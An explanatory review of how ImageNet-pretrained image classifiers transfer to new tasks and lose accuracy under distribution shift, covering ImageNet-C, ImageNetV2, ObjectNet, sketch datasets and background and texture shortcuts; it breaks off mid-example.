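# How ImageNet-Pretrained Image Classifiers Fail on Unfamiliar Images and Specialised Tasks

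## Pretrained image classifiers and why they were trusted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. For most of the following decade those examples came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and people who needed a classifier for some other job usually started from a network already trained on it. Such networks score well on photographs like those they learned from but much worse on many others, including ordinary photographs that people recognise easily. In some specialised work, such as reading medical scans, they help less than their users expected.

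Even so, people had good reasons to trust these classifiers. Between 2013 and 2018, several groups tested how far ImageNet training carries over to other tasks, and most of their results were encouraging.

### ImageNet and its scores

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect photographs for most of the nouns in English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, sorted under 21,841 word meanings. People usually use "ImageNet" to mean a smaller subset that the organisers of a yearly competition fixed in 2012. This subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The classes do not overlap, and some are very fine, such as the 120 that are breeds of dog.

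To fill a class, the organisers searched for its name and synonyms on image search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on an online marketplace to say whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling errors. The organisers collected and labelled the validation and test images in the same way as the training images, so a high score on them shows how well a network handles more photographs of that kind, but not how well it handles other kinds.

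A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those before it. The numbers that come out just before the final layer are the features, a summary of the image that in the early networks ran to 4,096 values. Write h for that list. The final layer gives each class k a score, zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, which is a weighted sum of the features with a separate set of weights for every class. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

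pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 1,000 classes, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the photograph shows.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable class matches the label. The competition mainly used a more lenient measure, top-5, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five most probable classes, because a photograph often contains several objects and ImageNet labels only one of them. The 2012 winner, a network with 60 million weights now called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later, the vast majority of entries were networks of the same family.

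### Reusing a network

Suppose a botanical garden wants to sort its visitors' photographs into 102 kinds of flower, and has 20 labelled photographs of each kind, or 2,040 in total. Oxford 102 Flowers, a real dataset used in two of the studies below, has the same dimensions. A network with 60 million weights, trained only on these photographs, will tend to memorise them and learn nothing that works on new ones. But a network already trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs may compute features that respond to colours, outlines and petals. Training on the larger collection is called pretraining, and using the resulting network as the starting point for the garden's task is called transfer.

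A linear probe adapts the network with the least computing. The garden replaces the final layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new one that has 102, and trains only that layer. The rest of the network is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. In fine-tuning, the garden also replaces the final layer but then continues training all the weights, so the features shift towards flowers. This takes more computing and risks memorisation when data are scarce. To judge whether either method helps, the garden has to compare it with training from scratch, which starts from random weights.

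Zero-shot classification does not use the garden's labelled photographs. The garden supplies the 102 flower names, and a network trained to match pictures with text picks the name that best fits each photograph. An ordinary ImageNet classifier cannot do this because it has a fixed list of outputs and cannot take text as input.

### What "new images" can mean

People describe largely unrelated situations as a classifier failing on new data. All of them could occur at the garden in one afternoon.

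ImageNet has a class for daisies, but a network trained on it may still misclassify a daisy photographed from below, at dusk, through greenhouse glass. Researchers call this sort of difference between training and test images a distribution shift. They compare in-distribution accuracy, measured on new images sampled in the same way as the training images, with out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on images of the same classes sampled differently.

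ImageNet has no class for foxgloves, so a classifier limited to its 1,000 classes will mislabel any picture of one. The softmax will still divide 100 per cent of the probability among those classes. A warning would be more useful, perhaps in the form of a low top probability. Identifying such pictures is called out-of-distribution detection. The name is confusing because the task is separate from maintaining out-of-distribution accuracy.

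Sorting the 102 flowers differs from both, because the garden has labelled examples and can retrain the network. How the original network would have labelled a foxglove doesn't matter, as long as its features are a good starting point. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) make the same distinction in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*. Transfer adapts the model with training data from the new task, usually with new classes, while tests under distribution shift usually apply the model unchanged to classes it already has. Nearly all the evidence that built trust in ImageNet networks concerns transfer.

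### The first results with reused features

Before these networks, people who built recognition systems designed their features by hand, for example by counting the directions of edges in each patch of an image. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, froze a network of AlexNet's design and trained linear classifiers on its features. Later networks easily beat its 57.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, but its features still outperformed earlier methods on other tasks. On Caltech-101, a standard set of object classes, it reached 86.9% with 30 training images per class, against 84.3% for a system that combined five hand-made features. On bird species it got 58.8%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. On 397 kinds of scene, it got 40.9% against 38.0%. The margin on scenes is small, but the network had not been trained to tell an abbey from a diner, because ImageNet's labels are mostly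 names of objects.

One of their tests comes close to a true distribution shift. The Office dataset shows the same kinds of object in Amazon product pictures, webcam pictures and pictures from a good digital camera. A classifier trained only on the product pictures got 11% of the webcam pictures right with hand-made features and 52% with the network's. When the training pictures came from the good camera instead, the figures were 39% and 91%. Donahue and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's features remove part of the difference between settings, which seems fair. Still, a classifier trained only on a small number of labelled webcam pictures reached 78%, so the one trained on product pictures was losing a lot of accuracy to the change of setting, even with the network's features.

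*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) tried the same recipe with another ImageNet network, OverFeat, on tasks chosen to be progressively further from its training. On the 102 flowers, the plain recipe scored 74.7%, below the 80.7% of the best earlier method, which had the advantage of first separating the flower from its background. Adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaling the features raised the recipe's score to 86.8%. On indoor scenes, the recipe scored 58.4% without these additions and 69.0% with them, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier method built on hand-made features.

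The group's weakest results were in image retrieval, which means finding other pictures of the same building or object. On sculptures, the network's features did worse than an older method. On Oxford buildings, they scored 68.0, while the best specialised system scored 81.7 but needed far more memory. The group still concluded that deep networks were now "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task".

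### How general each layer is

The standard explanation for this was that a network's early layers learn features that any vision task needs. Almost regardless of the training data, the first layer does learn to detect edges at particular angles and blobs of colour. The last layer, which has one output per class, is specific to its task. The features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tried to find where this happens.

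Yosinski et al. (2014) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then, for each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If this hybrid did as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general, at least between A and B. As a control, they also copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B.

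Layers one and two transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, layer three lost a little, and layers four to seven lost more. In the control, copying the middle layers back to the task they came from also reduced accuracy, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other in training and the retrained upper layers could not recover that fit. Much of the loss in the middle of the network therefore did not come from the change of task. At layers six and seven that effect faded, and the remaining loss came from features too closely tied to task A's classes.

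Features also transferred less well between more distant tasks. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, performance fell 25% by the final layer, compared with 8% for the random split. The transferred features still outperformed random features, which fell to near chance from the third layer on.

The result that did most to encourage pretraining came when the researchers let the copied layers keep learning. The hybrid then beat the network trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when they kept at least five layers. B had hundreds of thousands of images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gain. Nor does longer training, because a control trained for just as long showed no such gain. However, both halves of the data came from the same search engines and labelling procedure. "Dissimilar" here refers to subject matter, so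 the study offers little evidence about photographs from a different source.

### Do better ImageNet models transfer better?

By 2018 there were many ImageNet networks, and people tended to choose between them by top-1 accuracy. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether this was a good way to choose. They compared 16 networks, with top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 datasets. The datasets ranged from 2,040 training images of flowers to 75,750 of food, and included pets, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. They tested each network on each dataset with a linear probe, with fine-tuning and with training from scratch.

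The datasets differ in difficulty, so raw accuracies do not average well. Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% is much larger than a step from 50% to 51%, because it roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. They averaged each network's log odds over the 12 datasets and compared the result with its log odds on ImageNet. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, was 0.99 for linear probes, 0.96 for fine-tuning and 0.55 for training from scratch.

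Those first two correlations are about as strong as such results get, but each point behind them is an average over 12 datasets, which hides differences between them. The 0.99 also depended on the group retraining every network with the same settings. When they used ready-made, downloadable networks instead, the correlation for linear probes was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which switches off a random part of the features at each training step. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one per cent, yet they could damage the features by as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning mostly repaired the harm, but even at the time, someone who picked a downloaded network for a linear probe by its ImageNet ranking could have chosen badly.

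Pretraining improved accuracy less than expected on some datasets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but with the best network the gain was only from 92.7% to 93.3% on Stanford Cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on a set of aircraft. ImageNet has 12,455 training pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in Stanford Cars, but it sorts them into ten broad classes such as "sports car", whereas Stanford Cars has 196 classes based on make, model and year. Training on many pictures of cars apparently does not help much if the labels never require the distinctions that the new task needs. Pretraining did reliably speed up training, and fine-tuning got close to its best result about 17 times faster, on average, than training from scratch.

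### When training from scratch catches up

A more direct challenge came from object detection, where the program must draw a box around every object as well as name it. Nearly everyone in that field started training from ImageNet weights, but He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) started from random weights in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They used COCO, which has about 118,000 training images with about seven labelled objects in each, and kept the settings of Mask R-CNN, an existing detector tuned for pretrained networks. They changed only the length of training and the normalization method, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a workable scale.

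The result depended on the length of training. Detection researchers score their systems by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. After 180,000 training steps, a normal length at the time, the smaller of the two main networks scored 36.8 from scratch and 40.3 with pretraining. After 540,000 steps, it scored 41.3 from scratch and 41.1 with pretraining. Comparing them after the longer training is fair because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million images about a hundred times, which earlier comparisons had not counted.

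He and colleagues then cut the training set down to see where this would break.

| COCO training images | Average precision from scratch | Average precision with ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining becomes necessary once the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. The number of images is only a rough guide, since training from scratch never caught up on PASCAL VOC, an older detection set with 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each (77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining). The group suspected that the number of labelled objects and classes also matters.

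This seems to conflict with the lasting gain that Yosinski and colleagues had found on a large target dataset. The most likely explanation is that their two tasks both involved classifying photographs from one collection, while detection depends on knowing where objects are, which ImageNet's class labels do not record. The detectors trained from scratch were slightly better than the pretrained ones when the scoring required tightly placed boxes. With 2,040 photographs, the botanical garden should still start from a pretrained network.

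### The inference people drew

Fine-tuning a network with a high ImageNet score was a sound default, since it could be expected to save time at the least. Kornblith and colleagues described a stronger belief, that models which do better on ImageNet necessarily do better on other vision tasks, as an implicit hypothesis of the whole field. Some even hoped to "solve" computer vision by pretraining universal features on ever larger collections of the ImageNet type. Kaiming He and colleagues discussed this supposed path and noted that pretraining on a collection 3,000 times the size of ImageNet had so far raised average precision on COCO by about 1.5 points.

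The evidence did not support the word "necessarily". The strong correlations were averages over 12 academic datasets, and Fang and colleagues later found that networks with better ImageNet scores performed little or no better on several datasets collected for practical work. Almost every experiment had also given the network labelled examples of the new task before testing it. None had tested an unmodified ImageNet classifier on new photographs of its own 1,000 classes. Even so, by 2019 many people took a better ImageNet score to mean a better model for everything.

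## The first tests on new images, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested unmodified ImageNet classifiers on new or altered pictures of familiar classes, which the transfer studies had not done. Accuracy fell every time. The size of the drop is harder to determine, because each group changed something different about the pictures and critics soon found problems with two of the best-known figures.

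### Damaging the old photographs

The easiest way to get new test images is to damage old ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) proposed ImageNet-C, a test of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. A year later they replaced that paper with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their programs apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four are elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression and changes in contrast. Each corruption comes at five strengths, so every photograph yields 75 damaged copies with the same object, pose and label.

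ImageNet-C measures a network's average performance under damage that was not designed to fool it, unlike adversarial examples, which are made by calculating a tiny change that fools a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked people not to train networks on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur does not cope with other types, so a network trained on the test's corruptions would score well without being any better prepared for new kinds of damage.

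Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To make them comparable, the test divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet on the same images. Write E(s, c) for the network's top-1 error on corruption c at strength s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, in per cent.

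Suppose a network gets 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75% of the images wrong at the five strengths of fog, and AlexNet gets 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95% wrong. The sums are 275 and 375, so the network's corruption error for fog is 275/375, or 73%. The real corruption errors of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became a common point of comparison, are similar. The 15 values range from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass, and their average is 76.9%. The published mCE, which comes from unrounded values, is 76.7%.

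The 76.7% figure means that ResNet-50 makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes on the damaged images as AlexNet does, not that it gets 76.7% of them wrong. On undamaged photographs it makes 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative advantage is therefore considerably smaller on damaged images.

A variant of the score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs, so it counts only the errors that damage adds. In the invented example, suppose the network's error on undamaged photographs is 24% and AlexNet's is 44%. Over the five strengths, fog then adds 275 − 5 × 24 = 155 points of error to the network and 375 − 5 × 44 = 155 points to AlexNet, so the network's relative corruption error is 100%. The network is much more accurate than AlexNet in fog, but fog adds the same amount of error to both. Hendrycks and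 Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, with relative robustness barely changing from AlexNet to the ResNets.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C leaves out ordinary difficulties such as occlusions, shifts and rotations. A companion set from Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-P, does include small shifts, rotations and tilts, in sequences of more than 30 frames. However, its main score is how often a network changes its answer from one frame to the next, which measures consistency, not accuracy.

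### Collecting the test set again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing networks on ImageNetV2, a new set of images they made by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. This was a much milder test than corrupting images with effects such as synthetic snow. They argued that perhaps networks trained on ImageNet should not be expected to cope with such snow, because ImageNet contains few photographs of snow falling.

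The researchers who ran the first tests on new images worried that networks' ImageNet scores overstated how well they do on other photographs. For years, people had chosen network designs and settings by their accuracy on the same 50,000 validation photographs. Choosing this way can fit networks to those particular photographs even if nobody ever trains on them.

The group searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied almost all of the original validation set, for the name and synonyms of each class. They started with pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection closed. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might have relied on networks trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidates. Workers on the online marketplace that ImageNet used then looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed the class. At least ten workers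 saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency.

The grids also contained photographs from the original validation set, so the group could measure selection frequencies for old and new pictures under the same conditions. For each class, they sorted the old photographs into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones were drawn from that range. Finally, they checked every picture by hand and replaced mislabelled ones and near-duplicates. The finished set has 10,000 photographs and an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original.

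All 64 neural networks in the study were less accurate on the new images, with top-1 accuracy falling by 10.3 to 13.6 points. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which the group equated with about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, with no model moving more than five places in a list of 67 that also included three older systems.

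The newest networks lost slightly less than the older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause, although they could not rule out that it lowers every network's score by about the same amount. Chance could not explain the drop either, because it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one point.

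The remaining possible explanation was the choice of pictures, so the group drew two more test sets from the same candidates to measure its effect. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average instead of 11.8. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, it rose 2.1 points above the original level. Agreement among the workers clearly made a large difference. But the main set already had slightly higher agreement than the original, so its 11.8-point drop remained unexplained.

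### The statistical bias in ImageNetV2

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2. They showed that the new images had been poorly matched to the original ones, and that this error was very hard to detect from the selection frequencies used for the matching.

Every picture has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Ten workers give only an estimate. The estimate is right on average, but the likely direction of any error depends on where the picture came from. Most unfiltered Flickr results are poor examples of their class, so one that scores 0.7 is more likely to be a weak picture that the ten workers overrated than a strong one they underrated. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a filter, so most of them are strong, and one that scores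 0.7 is more likely to have been underrated. If you pair a new picture with an old one because both scored 0.7, the new one will tend to be harder to recognise.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These look the same as the trick coins on those ten flips, and only further flips would reveal the difference. The equivalent for ImageNetV2 would be to collect further ratings, which nobody had done.

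A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Assume that the true frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and that those of ImageNet follow the same distribution with α + 1 in place of α. If n workers rate each picture, the true frequencies in the matched set follow a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution

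With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 29% of the supposedly matched set would look like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers this share drops to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

If this account is right, fresh workers should tick the ImageNetV2 pictures less often than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new ratings per picture and found average frequencies of 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, where the earlier study had found 71% and 73%. The group attributed the rise in both figures to better data quality, partly from screening its workers. More importantly, the originals were now ticked more often than the ImageNetV2 pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the earlier study's raw data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from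 12 points to 14, as it should if noisy ratings are the cause.

They then estimated how accurate the networks would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched the original's. Reweighting the pictures by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This figure is still too high because forty ratings contain some noise. They reduced it to 4.6 with the jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes an estimate with one rating left out at a time to see how the bias depends on the number of ratings. Finally, they fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies that treated the workers' ticks as noisy measurements, which gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

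About 8 of the nearly 12 points therefore arose because ImageNetV2 has harder pictures than intended. The remaining 3.6 could come from other differences between the two collections or from years of tuning on the validation set, and the data are not enough to separate these causes. The correction rules out the most alarming interpretation of ImageNetV2, that classifiers lose 12 points on photographs equivalent to their usual test. But classifiers are still sensitive to how the pictures are selected. The harder pictures are correctly labelled, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points between the most frequently selected pictures and the matched ones, roughly the spread among all the networks after AlexNet in the study.

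### Photographs taken at home

Photographs shared online tend to show a chair upright, from a normal angle, in a room where chairs belong. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 both have this bias. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in unexpected rooms.

The researchers paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions named an object, without showing an example that might influence the worker's choice, and specified one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed the rotation. The researchers picked all of these at random, so a frying pan could end up on its side in a bathroom. They rejected about 48% of the 95,824 pictures submitted, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real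 object. The final set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes of household object. Only 113 of these are also ImageNet classes, so an unmodified ImageNet classifier can be tested only on those.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks on ObjectNet, from AlexNet to the best of 2018. The networks' top-1 and top-5 accuracies were both 40 to 45 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, named 29% of the objects correctly. It got 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% for plates and pitchers. Networks with better ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap remained. The group forbids others to train on ObjectNet, but in one experiment it retrained ResNet-152's final layer on some of the photographs. With 64 photographs per class, the network's accuracy on the classes shared with ImageNet reached only 50%.

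The group attributes the fall to the three things it varied, because accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles, and keeping only the favourable settings mostly restored the usual accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The group ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged the ranked results, and ranking noisy scores produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference. A shared class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. For a network that is right 29% of the time, chance typically moves a score on 40 photographs by about 7 points. The best and worst of four such scores will often differ by more than 10 points, so much of the gap between rooms could be noise. The overall fall of 40 to 45 points does not depend on this ranking.

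Borji raised a different objection in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). A photograph of someone's kitchen contains more than the object the worker meant to show. If a plate lies next to a microwave and the network answers "microwave", it gets no credit for recognising an object that is there. Borji argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused object recognition, naming an isolated object, with object detection, which includes finding the object in a scene. The remedy was to draw a box around the intended object and give the network only what was inside it. Borji's later paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), uses the 18,574 photographs in the shared classes and suggests that the difference between isolated objects and scenes could explain the whole drop.

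That seems too strong. Cropping can recover only the errors that surrounding objects cause, and it doesn't turn an upside-down teapot the right way up. ObjectNet's objects mostly sit in the middle of the picture with little or nothing in front of them. Top-5 accuracy also fell as far as top-1, although a model with five guesses could name both the microwave and the plate. Still, the objection weakens the comparison with people. Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary human accuracy of around 95%, but they asked their seven annotators which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than identifying the one object the photographer meant.

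### Sketches and other renditions

The ImageNet project instructed its workers to leave out drawings and paintings. People easily recognise a drawn cat, so drawings can test whether a network has learned more about cats than how they look in photographs. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch for this purpose. Its sketch-like images match the validation set in classes and number. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of the validation photographs correctly. On the sketches, it scored 12.0% in Wang and colleagues' baseline, as quoted in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), and a second AlexNet trained for the latter paper scored 10.3%.

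ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") covers more styles but fewer classes. Introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), it has 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in different textures and styles, including toys. The paper also notes that data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, can improve scores on ImageNet-C, although a study that used ImageNetV2 had concluded that such methods do not significantly improve robustness. A network that classifies blurred and noisy images more accurately may therefore do no better on new, undamaged photographs.

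The table below leaves out ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a network misclassified them. The ResNet-152 results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are the easiest to compare, although the ObjectNet result covers only the 113 classes that dataset shares with ImageNet. Percentages are top-1 accuracies.

| Test | What changes | Images | Classes | Result for a standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
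| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage, added to the validation photographs | 50,000 photographs, each in 75 damaged versions | 1,000 | ResNet-50: mCE of 76.7 (AlexNet = 100) |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 | ResNet-50: 63.3%, down from 76.1%; ResNet-152: 67.0%, down from 78.3% |
| ObjectNet | Room, rotation and camera angle, set at random | 50,000, of which 18,574 in shared classes | 313, of which 113 shared | ResNet-152: 29% |
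| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs | About 50,000 | 1,000 | AlexNet: 12.0%, down from 56.5% |
| ImageNet-R | Toys and other renditions in place of ordinary photographs | 30,000 | 200 | – |

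## Texture, background and other shortcuts as an explanation

The tests of 2018 to 2020 measured how far accuracy falls on new images, but mostly did not explain why. One popular explanation is that classifiers learn cues that accompany the object. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, then grass predicts "cow", and a network that relies on grass will do well on similar photographs but fail on a cow on a beach. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut.

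Most of the research concerns two possible shortcuts, the background and the texture of the object's surface. There is good evidence that networks use backgrounds, but researchers were still arguing about texture in 2026.

### Animals in front of new cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with three photographs of cows. A commercial tagging service recognised the cow in an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two photographs by the sea. The study's experiment used wild animals in the American Southwest, although later writers often describe it as a test on cows and camels.

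The pictures came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered when something warm or moving passes. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations, sorted into 15 classes such as coyote and bird. They further trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

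The network mislabelled 19.1% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. The region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so neither is likely to explain the difference. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones.

The results on cropped pictures are evidence against background as the only cause. If the network had failed at new locations only because it had memorised the old scenery, removing most of the scenery should have narrowed the gap in error between familiar and new locations. The gap did narrow in percentage points, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, as it had with whole pictures. Crops keep a little background, and new locations can also differ in lighting, camera and viewing angle. The network had clearly learned something specific to its ten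 locations, but the experiment can't show how much of it was scenery.

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because both the backgrounds and the species change. *WildIng* (2026), for example, still uses the 2018 camera-trap pictures to test the effect of geographical shift.

### Swapping the background

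*Noise or Signal* isolates the background more directly, by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The 2020 study uses ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes drawn from ImageNet. In one version of the test, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class, and in the other it gets a random background, which carries no information about the label. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that might reduce a network's accuracy, but both versions have them, so the difference in accuracy between the two, which the study calls the background gap, measures the effect of the background.

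Networks could classify images from the background alone with accuracy well above chance. The background also caused mistakes, especially when it came from a different class than the object. This is stronger evidence than the camera traps provide, because the objects stay the same when the background changes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the view, then held by many researchers, that networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. The paper studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and the ResNets, and used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled that image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability.

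The group made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. It used only originals that all four tested networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

The score, called shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture, then

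shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Suppose a network classifies 1,200 images, and its answer matches the shape in 160, the texture in 560 and neither in 480. Its shape bias is 160/720, or 22%, because the calculation excludes the 480 answers that match neither.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People leaned substantially towards shape even when the group told them to ignore it and name the texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in a control where the group filled black silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer, so the size of the bias depends partly on how the images are made.

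Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the label there, so a network has to use other features. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, and the group concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet and not from the design of the network. A related experiment suggests that ImageNet produces this bias because small local patterns are often enough to classify its images. A network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of anything large, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

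The paper's full title also claims that more shape bias improves robustness, but the evidence for this is mixed. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a much stronger shape bias but did slightly worse, at 77.3, partly because it was less accurate on undamaged photographs to begin with (60.2% against 76.1%). Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures reduced the error to 69.3, but this improvement could come from the greater variety of training images and have little to do with shape.

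### Why training picks up a cue it does not need

A network sometimes needs the background, as when a bush hides half of a cow and the grass is useful evidence of what the animal is. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines the more puzzling case in which a classifier uses the background even though shape always gives the right answer.

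Their simplest example reduces each picture to two numbers. Shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Say that 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The classifier computes

score = wₛ × shape + w_b × background

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. It could get everything right with w_b = 0.

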